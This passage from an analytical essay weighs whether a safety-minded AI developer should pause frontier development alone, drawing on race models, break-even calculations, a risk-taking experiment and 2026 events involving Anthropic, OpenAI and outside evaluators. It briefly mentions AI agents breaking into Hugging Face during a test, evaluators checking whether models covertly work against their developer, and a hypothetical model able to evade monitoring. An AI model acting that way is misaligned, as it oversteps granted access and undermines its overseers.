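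Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, 64 per cent in the group with the lowest risk and about 56 per cent in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

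They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that people tended to do what their opponent had just done. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the last round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 to 70 per cent. The estimate is not secure, because some pairs may simply have contained two bold players, who would both choose Unsafe often without copying each other. In the analysis planned beforehand, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

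Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, which gave the paper its title. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that adjusted for each player's first move and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on what the player had done before. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again.

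Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not establish cause, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. The researchers did not require any player to slow down. In a stronger test, they would tell some players to switch to Safe and then record what their opponents did. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people do, so they would be a poor substitute for human volunteers in such a test.

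The game's payoffs also determine a rival's best plan against a player known to be always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that plan is to play unsafe once and safe in the other eight rounds. The rival then wins by half a step, with a setback risk of under 7 per cent, and expects about 103 points. If it always played unsafe, it would also win, but the likely setback would reduce its expected earnings to about 49 points. If it always played safe, the two would tie and it would earn 59. The always-safe player loses the prize under the rival's best plan, but the rival takes far fewer risks than it would in a close race. A company could copy this plan only if it knew exactly how far ahead it was.

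### After the leader has slowed

If companies behave as the volunteers did, a leader that lets rivals catch up removes one of their reasons for cutting corners, because they can keep pace without taking that risk. The leader's caution may also encourage rivals to be cautious, as long as they can see it. The volunteers saw their opponent's choice after every round, but companies can see only that a rival has postponed a training run and know little about how carefully it works in the meantime.

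A company that pauses for longer than its lead returns behind a rival, with the same reason to hurry that its rivals had before. If it shortens its testing to catch up, the pause has only changed which company takes the risks. A company that plans to slow down alone therefore needs a plan for returning in second place, such as a minimum testing period that it keeps even when it is behind.

Another problem is that, in Armstrong's model with known abilities, a close race leaves the front-runner less room for precautions. In the experiment, players who were ahead after a safe round were less inclined to take risks, so a leader may be less cautious with a small lead than with a large one. Closing the gap could make the followers more careful and the front-runner less careful, and neither study measures which effect is larger.

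*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result without requiring followers to become careful. It models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In one possible outcome, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader can wait because the follower's racing adds no danger as long as it stays behind the leader. If the two draw level, both pause, unless they are already too far beyond the safe level, in which case both race. But in another possible outcome of the same model, both firms simply race, and faster safety research does not rule this out.

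Two papers make similar arguments about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) want the United States to pursue safety both alone and with others.

### Several winners and unknown risks

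In most of these models, a single winner takes the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, criticises this assumption and notes that AI development need not be winner-takes-all. For example, the three leading American companies all have paying customers.

Teams have less reason to cut corners when coming second is still worth something, which a lower e can represent in Armstrong's model. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises both teams' precautions from half to full. The review mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits widely, which would also reduce the incentive to cut corners.

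Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI matters. If the reckless team finishes its own AI a few months later, a win by the careful team, which has a one-in-eight chance, only postpones the disaster unless the careful team can use those months to prevent it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) varies the prize directly. Its laboratories choose how much effort to put into capability research, and it compares their choices with the level that would be best for all of them together. When one laboratory adopts that level alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. How rivals respond depends on how the prize is divided, and for some prizes they do not reinforce the restraint. More competitors make the problem worse, because each laboratory then requires a larger reduction in danger to accept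 another month of delay.

The assumption that Armstrong's teams know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster is at least as doubtful. In the earlier case of µ = 2 and e = 1, a self-interested rival answers full precautions with full precautions. But if the rival thinks that an AI built with no precautions would cause a disaster with probability r, rather than for certain, a little calculus shows that it drops all precautions once r is below two in nine, or 22 per cent. The careful team is then back to winning one race in eight. With e = 0.5, the threshold falls to 11 per cent.

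In Armstrong's race, a company that believed the 15 per cent risk assumed by Roussel and colleagues would take no precautions if it hated losing, but some if it could accept second place. So a rival's response to a pause may depend less on the pause than on whether the rival believes in the danger. But in the experiment, players saw their exact risk on the screen and were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, which suggests that better information about the risk may change behaviour less than the models imply.

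Rivals may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour Trap", in which a developer that thinks its rivals are less safe than itself hurries to build powerful AI first. If two developers each believe this about the other, both hurry. When one of them pauses, the other speeds up, believing that everyone will be safer if it finishes first.

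## The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders think that a developer more careful than its rivals makes AI safer by staying in the race, and that it should not stop alone even if it would like everybody to stop. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, it matters a great deal which organisations build powerful AI, since a number of them can. He says the founders believed that the overall risk could be lower with Anthropic than without it.

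### The safety-minded share

The safety-minded share is the part of frontier development done by developers who take more precautions than their rivals. If one of three equal developers is careful, the share is a third, and it drops to zero when that developer stops. One of the other two is then certain to build the most dangerous systems first, even though neither has become more reckless.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, summarises the February 2026 version. In that version, Anthropic argues that less careful developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone, an argument it repeated in June. It adds that if they did, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

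The loss from stopping is smaller if other developers are careful too. If two of three equal developers are careful and one of those two stops, the careful share of the frontier falls only from two thirds to a half. A company that thinks one of its rivals is careful therefore has less reason to fear stopping than a company that thinks it is the only careful one.

### A seat at the table

A company that stops also gives up some of its means of making other developers safer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who led the work on the new RSP, says there are ways to reduce AI risk that "you can only do if you’re a competitive frontier AI company". The means usually cited are advanced models to study, revenue, staff, and a voice in standards and law.

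Advanced models are useful to safety researchers both as subjects and as assistants. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. A laboratory with much weaker models could probably not have done this. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

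A developer that stops training new models keeps the ones it has, so its safety research would suffer little at first. The loss would grow as rivals' models became more capable than its own. Its researchers could pay to use those models, but they could not study their internals or retrain them unless the weights were open.

Revenue and investment pay for the computing power that both capability and safety research need. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to UA.News. Raising that money would have been much harder if the company had stopped building new models.

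The effect on staff is less clear. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If so, a pause might attract people as well as drive them away. Anthropic has also lost staff by staying in the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced in September that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards systems that would be difficult or impossible to control.

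On standards and law, Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without holding the industry back. A frontier developer that already follows the practice can show them that it is. In September, for example, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed later that month, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's commitment led to the recommendation, but a company with no frontier models could not have set this example.

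### The break-even chance

The argument depends on three probabilities. The chance of a good outcome is a if the careful developer is first to build AI powerful enough to settle how things turn out, and b if a rival is first. The careful developer's chance of being first if it carries on is f. If it carries on, the overall chance of a good outcome is therefore fa + (1 − f)b, which equals b + f(a − b).

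Let p be the chance that the others follow if the careful developer stops. Suppose that a joint pause would be worth a, because everyone would then have time to be as careful as the most careful developer. If nobody follows, a rival gets there first, which is worth b. Stopping is therefore worth pa + (1 − p)b, or b + p(a − b). As long as a is larger than b, stopping is better than carrying on when p is greater than f, and worse when p is smaller.

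For example, take a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and f = one third. The value of f fits three leading companies that are about level. The values of a and b are guesses from RogerDearnaley's comment on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. RogerDearnaley was explaining why a company with Anthropic's views would not stop alone. With these numbers, carrying on gives a 67 per cent chance of a good outcome. Stopping gives 60 per cent if nobody follows and 80 per cent if everybody does. Overall, stopping gives 62 per cent if p, the chance that the others follow, is one in ten, and 70 per cent if p is one in two. Stopping is the better choice only when p is above one third.

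The difference in safety, a − b, affects how much is at stake but not the break-even chance. A developer that is almost sure to win should stop only if it is almost sure that others will follow. A developer that is unlikely to win needs only a small chance that others will follow, though rivals may have little reason to follow a company that was losing anyway.

A joint pause may be worth more than a, because it would give even the careful developer time that it lacks in a race. If its value is c, stopping is the better choice when p is greater than f(a − b)/(c − b). With c = 0.9, the break-even value of p falls to 22 per cent.

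A stop may also do some good when nobody follows, by delaying the frontier. If the delay raises the chance of a good outcome by d, the break-even chance becomes (f(a − b) − d)/(c − b − d). Once d reaches f(a − b), which is 6.7 percentage points here, stopping does at least as well as staying even if nobody follows.

A developer that carries on may use its influence to help bring about a joint pause later, through a law or an agreement, and this possibility raises the break-even chance. Let q be the chance that such a pause happens even though the developer has not stopped. If the joint pause is worth a, the developer should stop only if p is greater than q + (1 − q)f.

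| Value of a joint pause | Other assumption | Chance of being followed above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 33% |
| 0.9 | None | 22% |
| 0.8 | Stopping adds 0.02 even if nobody follows | 26% |
| 0.9 | Stopping adds 0.02 even if nobody follows | 17% |
| 0.8 | A joint pause is 10% likely even if the developer carries on | 40% |

These figures are all for a permanent stop. A pause of a few weeks gives up less, but it also gains less if others follow. Suppose a six-week pause would lower the developer's chance of being first from 33.3 to 30 per cent. If nobody follows, the pause reduces safety by 0.67 percentage points, the fall in f multiplied by the 0.2 difference in safety. If the others follow, the order of the race stays the same and everyone has six more weeks for safety work. If that work adds one percentage point of safety, the pause is better than continuing when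 p is above 40 per cent. If it adds two points, the threshold is 25 per cent.

Karnofsky expects p to be low. He thinks there may be a long period when a company can't show that its models are safe, but no one can convincingly show that they are dangerous. He fears that a pause during that period would look like a false alarm. He also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But he accepts that pausing alone as a warning could one day be the best option.

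### Whether developers differ enough in safety

If a and b are equal, it doesn't matter who is first, and a developer loses nothing by stopping alone. Outsiders have little evidence on how much a and b differ. Companies publish different amounts about their risks, which is some evidence of how seriously they take them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google for risk reports that reveal alarming and embarrassing facts. He worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a legal requirement for such reports without revealing much, but he thinks the other three could too if they chose.

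Some people inside the companies see little difference between them. Coxon said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), posted in support of him. But Coxon was judging both companies against what he thinks the danger requires, and both could fall far short of that even if one is better than the other.

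Critics also argue that one company's extra testing and research can decide the result only if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, the rival will manage it too, because even a careless company doesn't want to lose control of its own AI. If it is extremely hard, the careful developer will fail as well. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", which would put the problem in that middle range. thezvi replies that Amodei has to believe this to justify his company's strategy, and gives no reasons for thinking Anthropic can build such AI safely.

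Lifland thinks the problem is at the hard end. He estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. If he is right, a few extra months of care by the winner would help little, and *a* would be only slightly higher than *b*.

The difference may also shrink if Anthropic's strategy works. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. More careful rivals would raise b, so Anthropic would risk less by stopping. If b rises from 0.6 to 0.75 while a stays at 0.8 and a joint pause is worth 0.9, the break-even chance falls from 22 to 11 per cent.

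### Whether taking part speeds up the race

The formula leaves out any harm the careful developer does by competing, such as pushing its rivals to work faster or giving them methods to imitate. This harm belongs in d, because it ends, at least in part, when the developer stops. In the worked example, if competing lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by more than 6.7 percentage points, the careful developer should stop even if nobody follows.

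Amodei says Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the influence it gains by leading against how much its lead speeds up the field. He says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi objects that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it leads others to do the same. According to 80,000 Hours, some critics think this partly or wholly cancels the good that Anthropic's research does. Karnofsky considers this view a serious misunderstanding of the strategic situation.

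Part of this dispute is over whether Anthropic sped up the race when it was founded and began to release strong models. It may have, but stopping now would not undo that, because other companies already have the methods, the customers and the investors. The decision to stop should depend on how much those companies would slow down from now on. If Karnofsky is right that some of them are waiting for an opening, they may hardly slow down at all.

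Lifland and his colleagues have modelled how much time some smaller steps would gain. In their model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait before internal use throughout the period of fastest progress, they project that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates suggest that d is small for the steps Anthropic announced in November. We can infer little from them about a complete stop by a leading company.

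### Whether influence depends on being first

In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy of improving the industry by example, which he calls the race to the top, still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason to settle for second or joint first place. Neither discusses a company that has left the frontier.

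METR has considerable influence although it builds no frontier models. When Anthropic argued in June that AI progress was accelerating, the first evidence it gave was METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. METR also worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. 80,000 Hours reports that Karnofsky thinks outside groups have their own advantages and can have as much impact as people inside the companies.

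But evaluators depend on developers for access. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and thezvi reports that neither has fully provided it, because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also need tests that are hard enough, and METR said that Claude Mythos Preview was near the upper limit of what it could measure. Supporters of staying at the frontier can add that without a careful company among the leaders, perhaps no developer would have given evaluators access. A law requiring access would remove this dependence.

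A developer that stopped would have advantages METR lacks. It would own recent models, employ people who had trained them and probably still have money. Its warnings might gain credibility, because it could no longer profit from exaggerating what its next model could do. These advantages would fade as its models and its staff's knowledge went out of date, perhaps within a year or two at the current pace of AI progress.

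Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows that even a frontier developer can have little influence over its own government when the government can turn to another frontier developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached an agreement to supply its own models instead.

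The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt the company commercially. By early June Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Many things besides the dispute affected that valuation, but a company could evidently turn down a powerful customer on principle and still prosper, partly because it had a leading product to sell to everyone else. A company that had stopped developing new models would eventually lack such a product.

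Government pressure continued. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. In September the White House recommended measures much like those Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic was at or near the frontier throughout, so the changes in how the government treated it must have had other causes, such as whether its aims suited the administration at the time.

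These cases suggest that leading is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. A frontier developer clearly has direct control over its own models, including the power to refuse some uses, test for longer and let evaluators in. This control is the strongest part of the seat-at-the-table argument, and a developer in second or third place has it as much as the leader does.

### An argument open to every developer

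The most serious objection is that every developer can use this argument to justify continuing. Suppose each of three companies believes that it has a 0.8 chance of handling powerful AI well and that its rivals have only a 0.6 chance. Each calculates that stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 6.7 percentage points if nobody followed. All three keep racing, although they agree that a joint pause would raise that chance to 0.9.

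Now suppose the companies are all wrong about themselves and the true figure for each is 0.6. Any of them could then stop without making the outcome worse, even if nobody followed, and any chance of starting a joint pause would make stopping worthwhile. They stay in the race to avoid a loss that stopping would not cause. The company that most overrates its own care also expects the largest loss from stopping, so an honest mistake keeps it in the race just as an excuse would.

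A developer that thinks it has nearly solved the problem will also see less value in a joint pause. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1 per cent if his own company gets there first. With a = 0.99, b = 0.6 and f = one third, the break-even chance would be 33 per cent even if a joint pause removed all risk, compared with 17 per cent if a = 0.8.

Critics also point out that those who make the argument profit from it. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing only a week before it raised the idea of a pause in June, and Fortune reported that some observers suspected it was trying to stir up excitement. 80,000 Hours notes that Karnofsky's wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in its success and means others cannot see him as independent. A financial interest doesn't make the argument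 wrong, but a, b, f and p are all matters of judgement, and Anthropic's leaders make those judgements about their own company.

Another danger is that the argument, in its simplest form, sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.1, carrying on would mean an 83 per cent chance of a bad outcome, yet stopping alone would still make sense only if there were at least a one-in-three chance that others would follow. This threshold assumes that a joint pause is worth no more than a. If a joint pause would still be worth 0.9, the break-even chance falls to 8 per cent, so a developer that finds AI more dangerous than it had thought should be much more willing to stop alone.

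Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely fits the extreme case of this reasoning, where a is close to zero. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he had reached that point. Karnofsky has said that, inside the company, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous when declaring it dangerous would have forced Anthropic to pause.

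Defenders can fairly answer that an argument may be sound for one company even though every company uses it. If one developer is much safer than the rest, and its rivals would ignore a pause, it should carry on. Outsiders can't rely on the developer's word for either condition. They would need evaluators to compare several developers by the same standard, and evidence of what rivals do when one developer slows down.

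## How one developer's restraint might spread to others

A rival that would rather keep racing may still follow a developer's restraint if its staff, customers or government push it to. Such pressure raises p, the chance that others follow, and the case for stopping alone largely depends on p. Anthropic has twice adopted a practice that rivals then took up at least in part, first a safety framework in 2023 and then embedded evaluators in 2026. Neither practice required anyone to stop work, so these cases are better evidence about how such practices spread than about how a pause would.

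### The race to the top

Amodei expects the race to the top to work through "market-like forces" as well as by example. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

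Hiring pressure can spread a practice only if good candidates have several offers, know which company follows the practice, and care enough to choose an employer on that basis. Losing those candidates must also cost a rival more than copying the practice would. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year and each lost researcher would have been worth $2 million a year more to the company than their pay. Losing ten researchers a year is then enough to make copying worthwhile. If a pause costs $2 billion, the company would have to lose a thousand. Hiring pressure can therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than it can spread a long pause.

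Amodei's account is the main evidence for the hiring effect, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If so, a rival would overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic spreads the race to superintelligence along with its practices. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field. That might be worthwhile if the practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks even the best of them are still far from adequate.

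If Anthropic leads the field, rivals may copy its practices, but AI development may also speed up. Nobody has measured either effect, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the copying raises the chance of a good outcome by 4 percentage points and the acceleration lowers it by 3, for a net gain of 1 point. If a company in second place had three quarters of the influence but caused only a third of the acceleration, it would gain 3 points and lose 1, for a net gain of 2, and second place would be better.

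### Employees who already work for rivals

Staff can also press their own employer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee letter from July, now has 1,386 signatories. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the American government to help develop the tools for it.

The letter's signatories asked nothing of their employers and did not promise to resign, refuse certain work or support a company that slowed down first. Several of them help run the companies: Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shane Legg (a cofounder of Google DeepMind) and Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist of Meta AI). In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, did ask laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

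Employees have power over a company if it can't easily replace them and they are willing to act together. The letter shows that many share a worry, but not that they would make sacrifices over it. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as of 28 July, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, perhaps because some feared how their employers would react.

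### Customers and insurers

Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect to job candidates, but gives no example. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems has good reason to ask how the developer tests and controls it. But the bank's incentive is only to prevent harm to itself, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't customers. Customers who ask for better testing may also object to a pause, because they want the next model.

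An insurer that had to pay for a developer's accidents would have a more direct reason to reward caution. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected claims are $100 million a year, so a practice that halves the chance could cut the annual premium by up to $50 million. The developer would adopt the practice if it cost less than the saving. This would work only if the law held developers liable and insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

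The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If an insurer has promised to pay at most $10 billion, a $1 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $10 billion one, so its premiums will not reflect the damage above that limit. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

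### Safety frameworks and the laws that followed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic's policy, and xAI published a draft.

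Lawmakers then began to require safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most capable models to a safety framework if they sign its safety chapter. California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

This is the best case for the race to the top, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. METR helped to develop the idea, the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and governments organised the promise in Seoul. Anthropic probably sped up the spread by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and still compete, but nobody knows by how much.

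The frameworks also spread while they required little sacrifice. A developer can publish one without delaying any model, and has to consider a delay only if a model reaches a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready. Even then, the developer usually decides for itself whether the threshold has been reached and whether the safeguards are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical framework in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then the safeguards. Outside assessors can support either assessment.

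Turning a practice into law can also lead developers to write a second, less substantial version of it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its RSP. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

Lawmakers are most likely to copy a practice when a company has shown that it is workable, when officials can check compliance, and when the companies that already follow it want the others to be required to do so. Anthropic has tried to repeat this process with newer practices. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would require developers to publish a safety framework, produce a risk report at least every six months, and give notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to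 them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from picking the most lenient evaluator.

A pause is harder to write into law than a requirement to publish a document. Officials can easily check whether a company has published something, but a law requiring a pause has to define what danger triggers it and what evidence would allow development to resume.

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for anyone else. Amodei left the other parts of his plan, limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries and then worldwide, to agreement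 between companies and governments.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, almost immediately said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

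Anthropic took longer to keep the promise. It first named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Accenture also seems to fail the financial independence test in Anthropic's own proposed rules.

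In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News adds that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

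OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Developer | Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Removal of customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
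| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Look for signs that models covertly work against their developer, with six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to and can withhold some information |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review alignment tests over six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
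| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give outsiders real access to unreleased models and training data, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that this access is nothing like an employee's. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

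OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees the company had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

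Anthropic's example clearly prompted Altman's promise, but other pressures probably helped to produce the agreements, so a rival in less trouble might have done less. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, and that California had just sued OpenAI over safety failures.

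Even incomplete access can produce evidence that changes minds. METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast came from its work inside the company. Many researchers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings from METR's published report, including the analysis of what might hold progress back.

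### Whether a real pause would persuade governments

In 2026, writers on an internet forum argued that a pause by Anthropic would have a far greater effect than its leaders assumed. One proposed that the company stop capability work for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this and publicly ask other labs to join. The writer thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind would find it very hard to refuse, and that politicians would take the danger seriously once a company gave up revenue over it. Governments had already paid attention when Anthropic merely withheld Mythos. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might continue, but in the writer's view they could not catch up much in three months.

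The proposal relies partly on the idea that acts of principle have helped Anthropic commercially, as its refusal to give way to the Pentagon seemed to. One commenter pointed out in reply that refusing one customer is very different from ending all work on better models. The commenter also thought that Anthropic could pause unilaterally only once, and that its pause would be very unlikely to start a global one.

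Another post, from around the start of April 2026, is an invented news report of Anthropic pausing its training runs. In the story, markets fall, the company gives only a vague reason, and five countries quickly issue a joint statement. Several readers found the quick joint statement the least believable part. The author conceded that real governments would react more slowly, and put the chance of adequate legislation below one half even after a serious international effort. The author claimed only that a pause would be a major event, so nobody should assume that rivals would continue as before.

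One commenter argued that a company's pause will persuade others only if it comes with proof that would frighten outside experts. If the public has to ask why the company paused, the commenter said, the pause has failed. The commenter's example was OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 with a vague statement and failed to win people over.

Another commenter described what such a pause might involve. Anthropic would first find that none of its usual arguments for safety held, because the model was capable of serious harm, inclined to cause it and able to evade monitoring. It would spend weeks trying to fix the model, then ask METR and Britain's AI Security Institute to review the evidence. If other laboratories privately reported similar problems, Anthropic would present its findings to them and ask Congress to make everyone pause. Even then, its safety research might suffer badly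 if it could no longer afford computing power.

Governments would also have to believe the company and be willing to act. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the appeal came from a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

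But an author risks little by publishing an essay. A long stop would be harder to dismiss as publicity, because it would put the share sale and the lead at risk. It might not move a president who cares mainly about beating China and might see the stop as a reason to support Anthropic's competitors. The September reactions are therefore some evidence against the forum writers' hopes, but not a test of them.

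### Why willingness to stop together has not produced a stop

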